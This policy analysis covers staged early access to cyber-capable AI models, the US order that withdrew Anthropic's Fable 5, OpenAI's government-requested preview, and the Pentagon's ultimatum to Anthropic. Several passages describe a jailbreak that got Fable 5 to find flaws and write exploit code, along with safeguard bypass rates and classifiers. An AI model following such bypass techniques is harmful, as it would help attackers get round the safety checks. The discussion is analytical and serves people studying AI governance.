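The best length of early access depends heavily on the assumptions. It drops from 24 weeks to 12 if there is one flaw instead of two, partly because the defender can attempt only one step a week. A higher delay cost also shortens it. Among the success rates, those for testing and writing patches affect attacks and welfare most, and the rate for working backwards from a patch affects them least.

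Landolt and colleagues also checked whether errors in the success rates would change the developer's choice. For each of four successive model upgrades, they drew the rates at random 150 times and solved the game for one flaw with each draw. For the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, early access was the best policy in 80% of draws and prevented 14% of attacks on average. For the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, it was the best policy in 95% of draws and prevented 23% of attacks on average.

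Nobody measured those success rates, however. The researchers had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, gave all five the same benchmark results and company documents, and averaged their answers. Because one model played all five, their answers aren't independent and may share the same mistakes. The spread of the random draws depends on how much the five disagreed, so it is probably too narrow.

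The estimated rates imply that a defender using Mythos Preview needs about seven weeks to get from finding a flaw to shipping a patch. As a rough comparison, Anthropic reports an average of two weeks for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. That average probably excludes flaws that are still unpatched, which would leave out the slowest repairs, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the timeline based on those rates.

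The delay cost is even less certain. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and settled on one for which an intermediate period is best. In their model, longer early access can't hurt the defender, because it only keeps the attacker on a worse tool. The finding that some early access is worthwhile therefore mostly reflects an assumption that the delay cost is low. By their figures, 24 weeks of early access is better for the developer than public release only if the weekly delay cost is below 0.145, about three times the assumed value. The developer in the model also counts the defender's losses as its own. A real company might not, and the researchers accept that it could choose a period too short for everyone else.

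The case for giving defenders access first is much stronger than the case for making their head start 168 days. Landolt and colleagues call their conversion from game rounds to calendar time approximate.

### Project Glasswing

OpenAI staged the release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, starting with a small version. Anthropic instead staged access by user when it launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview.

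Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. It said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the general public. The company said it was hurrying to help defenders because similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers less committed to safety.

The best-documented results come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148.

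Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). A criminal couldn't necessarily have used a high-severity flaw straight away, because an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection. Mozilla generally fixes flaws without checking whether they could be combined in this way.

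The increase from 22 to 271 also can't all be due to the new model. In the meantime Mozilla had built a system that lets a model write and run tests to confirm a suspected flaw, and Mozilla credits the increase to both better methods and better models. Anyone could have built a similar system around a publicly available model. Mozilla recommends doing so immediately, because its own system was already working when Mythos Preview arrived and switching models was trivial.

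Mozilla could also fix what it found. It shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. Few open-source projects have close to that many people.

By May 22, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they considered high or critical. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those were high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

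That is 14%, though the count came early in the 90-day window and probably missed some patches. Even so, Anthropic describes the system as overloaded and says some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. This fits the finding in *The Oracle's Gambit* that writing and testing patches matter most. Defenders who can't keep up with the repairs waste much of their head start, and they may benefit more from extra engineers than from a longer head start.

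On June 2, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On October 6, it opened a larger scheme in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, and it moved existing Glasswing members into one of those levels.

### Astra and Argon

OpenAI had already taken a broader approach than Glasswing. On April 14, a week after Anthropic's announcement, it said it was expanding its own program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. They could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model trained to be more permissive about security work.

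OpenAI restricted access to some of GPT-6 Astra's abilities rather than to the whole model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had given a model that rating. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra broadly two days later, with safeguards against such use. Only a small group of testers got its advanced cyber abilities at first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to a wider group of defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

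This arrangement lets the public use Astra for everything else, so OpenAI gives up much less than it would by holding back the whole model. But attackers get the model too, and only the safeguards keep them from its most dangerous abilities. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to bypass those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses automated filters and account monitoring, so the remaining 8.5% would not necessarily have succeeded in practice. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, by contrast, the attacker has no access to the new model until the early period ends.

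Google's approach to Gemini 4 Argon, announced on September 30, was closer to Anthropic's. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that vetted security specialists got the model first, without its usual guardrails, through Google's Fairwind Program. *What is Gemini 4 Argon* (The Indian Express) reports that paying developers and subscribers to Google's top consumer plan were to get it next, followed by a wider release.

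Google says it needs a phased approach to release such abilities safely and will use the testers' feedback to improve its safeguards. The Indian Express adds that Google wants to avoid a conflict with the US government like the one Anthropic had. This is the newspaper's own interpretation, but it may be true, and Google is taking part in the government's voluntary pre-release process.

Google set no date for public access at launch, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Anthropic had also set no date for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's September 1 announcement gave no date for wider access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the developer announces in advance how long early access will last and sticks to it. Leaving the date open lets a company wait until its safeguards are ready, but it also removes the pressure that makes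 a 90-day deadline work. Defenders who don't know when attackers will get the model may put off expensive repairs.

### Objections to letting the developer choose

Early access lets a private company decide who is protected first. Glasswing's named partners were mostly large American technology companies, and Anthropic acknowledges that the first group did not represent some industries well, including power, water and healthcare. A security company with early access may also win customers from one without it.

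Anthropic replies that fixing its partners' software protects billions of people who never use the model, because that software is so widely used. This is a good argument for starting with the makers of operating systems and browsers, but their fixes do less to protect a hospital with its own aging software. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools. Even after the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 members, roughly one for every thousand in that estimate.

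Exclusion can also hurt defenders during an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, says that Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the attack, and that Daybreak Blue fixes this gap. Organizations that need access in an emergency have no time to apply for it, so a developer would have to approve them beforehand.

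Clear eligibility rules would reduce the developer's discretion, as would letting someone else decide. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be ideal for running such work in the medium term. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, doubts that AI companies can be trusted to police themselves. He calls for outside oversight and accountability in an Infosecurity Magazine article, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*.

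Another objection is that early access stops helping once attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Anthropic may have had less time than that, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level on AISI's cyber tests in the spring. *The Oracle's Gambit* leaves out rival developers, so its 24 weeks is only an upper limit if a rival releases an equivalent model sooner.

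A rival's closed model doesn't necessarily end the head start, though, because its developer can still block attackers, unlike the developer of an equivalent open-weight model. Nick Mo, chief executive of Ridge Security Technology, told Infosecurity Magazine that open-weight models already have similar abilities and that restricting access only makes things harder for legitimate customers. Epoch AI estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills, which suggests that he overstates how close they are. But that lag is short for an organization that needs several months to get access and install repairs.

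Access can leak as well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each member independently has a one-in-1,000 chance every month of letting an attacker use the model. Over six months, the chance of at least one leak would be 26% with 50 members and 70% with 200. Admitting more defenders therefore makes the program fairer but harder to secure. Anthropic requires new members to meet its security standards before they get the model. It can also cut off a stolen account, but it could not take back a stolen copy of the weights.

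The findings also need protection, because a thief would not need the model to exploit them. In May, Anthropic had not yet reported 827 confirmed high or critical flaws to the maintainers of the affected software. The company had already had one leak before Glasswing began, when a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft announcement of Mythos, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. That leak did not give anyone access to the model.

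Finally, restricting access is good advertising, because a company that calls its model too dangerous for the public is also telling customers how powerful it is. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate after the April launch over whether Anthropic was exaggerating an ordinary improvement. Mozilla's 271 fixes are good evidence that the model was useful, but they can't show why Anthropic restricted it. The danger could be real even if Anthropic also welcomed the publicity.

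OpenAI also has a commercial interest. According to Fortune (2026), it sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Early access can serve as a free trial for such products. Once their credits run out, Glasswing's members pay for Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) that they send and $125 per million that they receive. But a company gives up sales while it keeps a model from the public, and a company interested only in publicity could restrict a model for a week or two instead of several months.

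### Do early recipients become allies?

Early access might also gain a developer political allies. A company that relies on a model has a reason to defend its developer against a regulator or a rival, which would make it harder to coordinate a response against the developer. Mozilla's results supported Anthropic's claims in the debate over hype, but Mozilla was reporting on its own browser, which is quite different from taking Anthropic's side in a political dispute. Anthropic's reports on Glasswing don't show whether its partners became allies either, since they cover the flaws the partners found and not the positions they took later.

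The US government's order in June to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a more useful test of partners' loyalty. But even a partner that publicly opposed the order may only have wanted to keep a tool it was using. Support for Anthropic in a dispute that didn't affect the partner's own access would be stronger evidence of an alliance. Google was a Glasswing launch partner in April but was offering security specialists a competing model by the end of September, which suggests that such loyalty has limits.

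## Releasing before a government has decided, and being ordered to withdraw

A developer that doesn't want to wait for a government to decide can release a model first. Officials who then want to withdraw it have to take it away from people who already have it, which is harder than blocking its release.

### Why a fait accompli works or fails

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, explained the advantage in *Arms and Influence* (1966). If two sides both want to avoid a clash, the one that has already arranged things to its liking can wait while the other decides whether to start one. Schelling also argued that making people undo something is usually harder than deterring them from doing it, because they have to back down in public, whereas people who were deterred can say they never meant to act.

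In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman compares two ways of gaining territory. A state can threaten its neighbor until the neighbor hands over land, or it can seize the land and bet that the neighbor won't fight to get it back. He found that since 1918 states have gained territory far more often by seizing it than by making threats. The gain usually has to be small enough that the other side would rather lose it than fight. Argentina lost such a bet in 1982, when it seized the Falkland Islands and Britain sent a fleet to retake them.

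Releasing before a government has decided is a much worse bet when the government can easily reverse the release. A woman can have her neighbor's car towed off her lawn, but if he cuts down her tree, taking him to court won't bring it back.

Suppose officials value keeping a model off the market at 10 and count the work and political trouble of issuing an order as a loss of 2. If they act before the launch, they come out 8 ahead. After the launch, an order also disrupts customers. If officials count that disruption as a loss of 1 in the first week, they are still 7 ahead and will order the model's removal. If the disruption has grown to 9 after six months, the total loss of 11 exceeds the gain of 10, so they will leave the model on the market.

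A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't need to wait six months, because people can copy the files within hours and no order can remove every copy. If taking down the original files would prevent only a tenth of the harm, an order has a benefit of 1 for officials and still has a downside of 2, so they have little reason to issue it even on the first day.

A developer can switch off a *hosted* model, one that runs on its own computers, in an evening. But by then rivals may have started *distillation*, sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this.

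### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the White House on Thursday, June 11. He brought it up during a call about something else and then spoke to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told POLITICO that the company was answering a request for feedback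 (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. A senior White House official told POLITICO that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked.

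The times are consistent with parts of both accounts. Ninety minutes from 1 p.m. is 2:30, and the order didn't arrive until 5:21, so the two sides had nearly three more hours to talk. POLITICO reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took part in three calls with officials, asked for more time and information, and made no commitment to remove the model.

The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). This covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick also warned of criminal and civil penalties.

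The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American citizens, who could legally have kept using them. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

### What officials knew before the launch

The US government saw Fable 5 before the public did. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company worked with the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers in the weeks before the launch, and that they and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. POLITICO also reports that the administration and AISI reviewed the model.

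There is weaker evidence that anyone approved the release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and the government had not objected. A person close to the company said Anthropic had received approval to deploy the model, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

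It isn't clear who could have given that approval. On June 2, a week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary system for testing frontier models, in which developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). But the agencies had barely had time to set up the system.

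Officials may also have disagreed with each other. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, reportedly because of access to Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

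Officials had tested Fable 5 before Anthropic released it, so the release did not surprise the government. But at the time, no one had clear responsibility for approving or rejecting the model. An agency that has raised no objection can still object later, and other agencies may never have agreed with it.

### The evidence and the best case for each side

On June 12, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In a demonstration of the technique, the model found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic later added that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

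Anthropic then tried to reproduce the results with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

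These tests show that the examples in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous, but they don't rule out that the same technique could have produced something worse. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic denies this, and the government has not published evidence that would settle the dispute.

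The government had a serious case for acting anyway. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for the public without safeguards, and someone had bypassed some of those safeguards within two days. A White House official told POLITICO that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings. They could not know what else the technique could do, and a pause is easier to undo than a successful attack. If a two-week pause costs $100 million and an attack would do $10 billion of damage, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that attack by more than one percentage point.

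But if attackers can do the same thing with Haiku 4.5, removing Fable 5 hardly lowers that chance, which is Anthropic's best argument. The company also argued that every model on the market is vulnerable to some jailbreaks, so a rule that any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases. And it had given notice, cooperated with testing and heard no objection before it received a demand with a 90-minute deadline and no written evidence.

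The order was also a poor match for the jailbreak, because it named only foreigners and an American criminal could use the technique just as easily. Lutnick's stated legal concern was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a separate concern, that a group linked to China had reportedly gained access to Mythos. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly defended the decision as a response to the jailbreak and said it had nothing to do with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration, including one with the Pentagon.

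Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says that CAISI has since tested both the original and the new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's technical findings alone seem unlikely to have justified the order, though CAISI may have done some of this testing after the order was issued.

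### Getting the models back

By Sunday, June 14, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that appropriate safeguards were in place. Fable 5 remained unavailable until he withdrew all the controls on June 30. It returned to users worldwide on July 1, nearly 19 days after the shutdown.

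Before Fable's return, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which inconveniences legitimate users.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government, some of which extended existing work:

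- It would give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.
- It would quickly notify the government of serious jailbreaks and misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

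Lutnick's letter of June 30 contains a shorter list. According to a Reuters report carried by DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed, which gave Anthropic a reason to keep cooperating after its models were back.

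Neither side has said which of these steps persuaded the government. The classifier addresses the complaint in Amazon's report, but most of the commitments concern later models, and a government worried only about that jailbreak would not have needed those. The government may have wanted better notice next time, or it may have used the shutdown to get promises that it couldn't require by law.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. Under its proposal, a jailbreak is more serious if it gives attackers abilities they can't get from existing tools, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. Such a scale would have given the two sides something more specific to discuss on June 12, though they could still have disagreed about the scores, especially if the government had secret evidence.

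### Reactions abroad

The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore access. The Next Web reports that a source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. The European Union was also lobbying for an exemption, according to Chandler (2026) in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*.

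Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords on June 16 that no government took AI sovereignty and security more seriously than Britain's. As evidence, the minister said that AISI had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to Mythos and Fable before release, and that the government was investing £1.6 billion in the country's own AI capabilities, with £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware.

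But early access gave Britain no control over the models. AISI could warn the government about risks, but it couldn't keep British users connected once Washington had acted. The investment might eventually help by giving Britain a better alternative, though £1.6 billion is small compared with the $65 billion Anthropic had recently raised in a single funding round.

In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), a specialist named Chorzempa argues that export controls encourage other countries to develop alternative suppliers, citing those that looked for new sources of rare earths after China restricted its exports. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes both the ban and its reversal, arguing that such volatility undercuts safety and governance worldwide. For a foreign hospital choosing a supplier,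 the return of Fable 5 after 19 days is only partly reassuring, because Lutnick can impose the controls again.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the request to wait

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, on June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. It gave only a small group of partners access at first, then released the model to the public on July 9.

OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. A source told Axios that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had made the request (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Quartz (2026) reports that the first group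 had 20 partners.

The reported reason was that GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos's. Lutnick also reportedly wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. If the account of the NSA's objections to Anthropic is right, he had good reason to check.

CAISI carried out further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman said afterwards that the company had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He didn't say what the changes were, so we can't tell whether the delay made the model safer.

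OpenAI accepted the delay but said that government-controlled access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It called the preview the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. The public release came 13 days later.

The White House denied that OpenAI had needed permission. After a source described the government as giving OpenAI a "green light", an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. The official noted that Trump's executive order of June 2 bars mandatory licensing. The preview was therefore legally voluntary. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's model off the market, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

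OpenAI probably had other reasons to cooperate besides fear of those tools. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown.

### Acting before or after a release

Both OpenAI and Anthropic showed their models to the government before releasing them, so asking first doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI was treated better. The clearer difference is that OpenAI let officials limit its first customers and waited until they stopped objecting, while Anthropic treated the lack of an objection as enough to go ahead.

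Judging by these two cases, OpenAI's approach looks better. Its public launch came 13 days after the preview, and it didn't have to take a product away from anyone. Anthropic's customers lost a model they had already started using, and they were without it for longer than OpenAI's customers had to wait. However, OpenAI had better relations with the administration, and its talks came after officials had spent two weeks working through similar problems with Anthropic. With only one recall and one staged launch to compare, we can't tell how much each of these factors contributed to the difference.

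The Fable case shows that having many users isn't enough to protect a hosted model from being withdrawn. Anthropic described it as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the government made the company remove it anyway. But those people had had access for only three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. We don't know whether officials would have done the same a year later, after banks and hospitals had rebuilt their systems around Fable 5, or what they would have done if Anthropic had refused.

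An authority benefits from waiting until after a release, because far more people can then test the product. Amazon's report reached the White House two days after the launch, even though the government and others had already spent weeks testing the safeguards. Waiting also prevents a company from using one cautious office's early objection to blame the government for every delay.

The drawback is that everyone has to decide in a hurry. The Commerce Department did not put the order through an interagency review, and Kessler said the law didn't require one. A rival has also seen that a phone call about a jailbreak can help take a competitor's product off the market. That could make companies more willing to report dangerous flaws or to exaggerate small ones.

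It also leaves courts little time. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was legally new because the department had for years held that remote access to software was not an export. Harvard Law Review similarly argues that someone who sends Fable a question and gets an answer never receives the model itself, although the government could reply that distillation lets users extract its abilities. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, eleven days after the shutdown, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. The order was also a fait accompli in this respect, because Anthropic complied within hours, long before a court could decide whether it had to.

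We can't tell from this episode whether the recall prevented any harm. Anthropic said on June 12 that it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, and we can't observe what attacks might have happened over the next 19 days if Fable 5 had stayed online. A lack of attacks during that time could mean that the order stopped them or that none would have happened anyway.

Recalling published weights would be much harder. Harvard Law Review's essay suggests that giving someone a model's weights probably does count as releasing technology, so the government would have a stronger legal case for stopping a transfer abroad. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so a government could lose much of its legal control along with its practical control once the weights are published. It would have to act before publication, yet the White House's voluntary testing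 framework reportedly covers only closed models.

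## Setting a deadline while negotiating with a rival supplier

A buyer that wants its suppliers to drop a condition needs at least one of them to agree. It can make a joint refusal less likely by giving them little time to answer and negotiating with each one separately. In February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop its last two limits on military use of its models, while reportedly working out a deal with OpenAI.

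### Two suppliers and one buyer

Suppose a buyer wants two AI suppliers to drop their limits on how it may use their models. If both refuse, the buyer has no other supplier and accepts the limits. Each supplier then gets a payoff of 7, with 5 from business and 2 from keeping its limits. If only one agrees, that supplier takes most of the work and gets 10. The buyer punishes the other, which loses 4 in business but gets 2 for keeping its limits, for a total of −2. If both agree, they share the work and get 5 each.

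| | The other refuses | The other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 7 | −2 |
| Sign | 10 | 5 |

Each supplier does better by signing, by 3 if the other refuses and by 7 if the other signs. So both sign and get 5 each, although they would have got 7 each if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Promising each other to refuse doesn't help the suppliers much, because each would gain 3 by breaking its promise. They could write an enforceable agreement, but that takes time, and competitors who agree on which terms to accept may be breaking antitrust law. They might also refuse if they expect to face the same demand again. Suppose that once either supplier signs, both will sign in every later round. A supplier that signs while the other refuses then gains 3 now but loses 2 in each later round, so refusing is worthwhile if each round has at least a 60% chance of being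 followed by another. A buyer can weaken this incentive to refuse by offering one long contract instead of several short ones.

A supplier that cares enough about its limits may refuse even if its rival signs. If it expects the rival to sign, it would gain 5 by signing and lose 4 in business by refusing, so it refuses only if it values keeping its limits at 9 or more. If it expects the rival to refuse, a value of 5 is enough.

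When the value is between 5 and 9, each supplier's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At a value of 7, for example, each gets 12 if both refuse but only 3 if it refuses alone, so each will refuse if it trusts the other to refuse, and sign otherwise. A single phone call might reassure them both, so a short deadline harms the suppliers most in this range.

Ilya Segal's *Coordination and Discrimination in Contracting with Externalities* (2003) studies this kind of problem, in which one party's contract changes what another party gets (an externality). It shows how a buyer can "divide and conquer" by offering one party enough to sign even if everyone else refuses, then offering the next party just enough to sign once the first has.

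When both suppliers value their limits at 7, the buyer must offer the first slightly more than 2 on top of the normal contract, because signing alone brings that supplier 10 and a joint refusal would bring it 12. The second supplier can then expect only 3 from refusing, so it signs for 5 without any extra payment. The buyer therefore spends a little over 2 beyond the normal contracts to prevent a joint refusal worth 24 to the two suppliers together.

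### When to reveal the other deal

The order of negotiations matters too. In *Sequencing to Build Coalitions* (1996), James Sebenius of Harvard Business School advises working backwards from the party whose agreement is hardest to get and asking whose support would help to win it. In one of his examples, the first President Bush gathered international support for using force against Iraq before he asked Congress. Members of Congress who voted no would then be opposing a coalition that much of the world had already joined.

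That approach requires the last party to know what the others have done. A buyer that negotiates secretly with a second supplier keeps the two suppliers from sharing information, but the first won't concede in response to a deal it doesn't know about. If the buyer wants both signatures, it should keep the second negotiation private until it has a deal, then tell the first supplier before the deadline. If it never reveals the deal, it can still walk away more comfortably because it has a better outside option.

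A deadline is persuasive only if the buyer is willing to let it pass without a deal and signing spares the supplier the threatened punishment. A supplier that expects to be punished whether or not it signs has no reason to sign.

### Three days in February

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The military had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

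On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been discussing terms by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, since early December. The emails, which became public during the litigation, show them exchanging draft contract language and arguing about substance. Lin describes the private negotiations as consistently respectful.

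Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday, February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He then gave the company until late Friday afternoon to accept "all lawful uses". (Lin's order gives the deadline as 5:00 p.m., and press reports give it as 5:01.)

If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. The government usually reserves that label for companies it considers extensions of foreign adversaries, according to Gold's *The clock is ticking down on a critical Pentagon deadline for Anthropic*. Hegseth might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president emergency powers over industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

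These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the other that it is essential. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, told Gold that the government really wanted to keep using Anthropic's technology and was applying every source of leverage it could find.

*How talks between Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell apart*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by The Indian Express, draws on interviews with a dozen people who knew about the negotiations. They say that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a deal with Michael on Wednesday, the day after the ultimatum, and that OpenAI and the Pentagon had a rough framework within a day. On Thursday, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's demand.

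By Friday the two sides were reportedly close. The Pentagon was ready to remove phrases such as "as appropriate", which would have let it reinterpret its promises later, according to an *Atlantic* report summarized in The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. The main remaining dispute was whether the Pentagon could use Claude to analyze commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and browsing histories. Anthropic reportedly offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under foreign surveillance law, but wanted a binding promise that the commercial data would be off limits.

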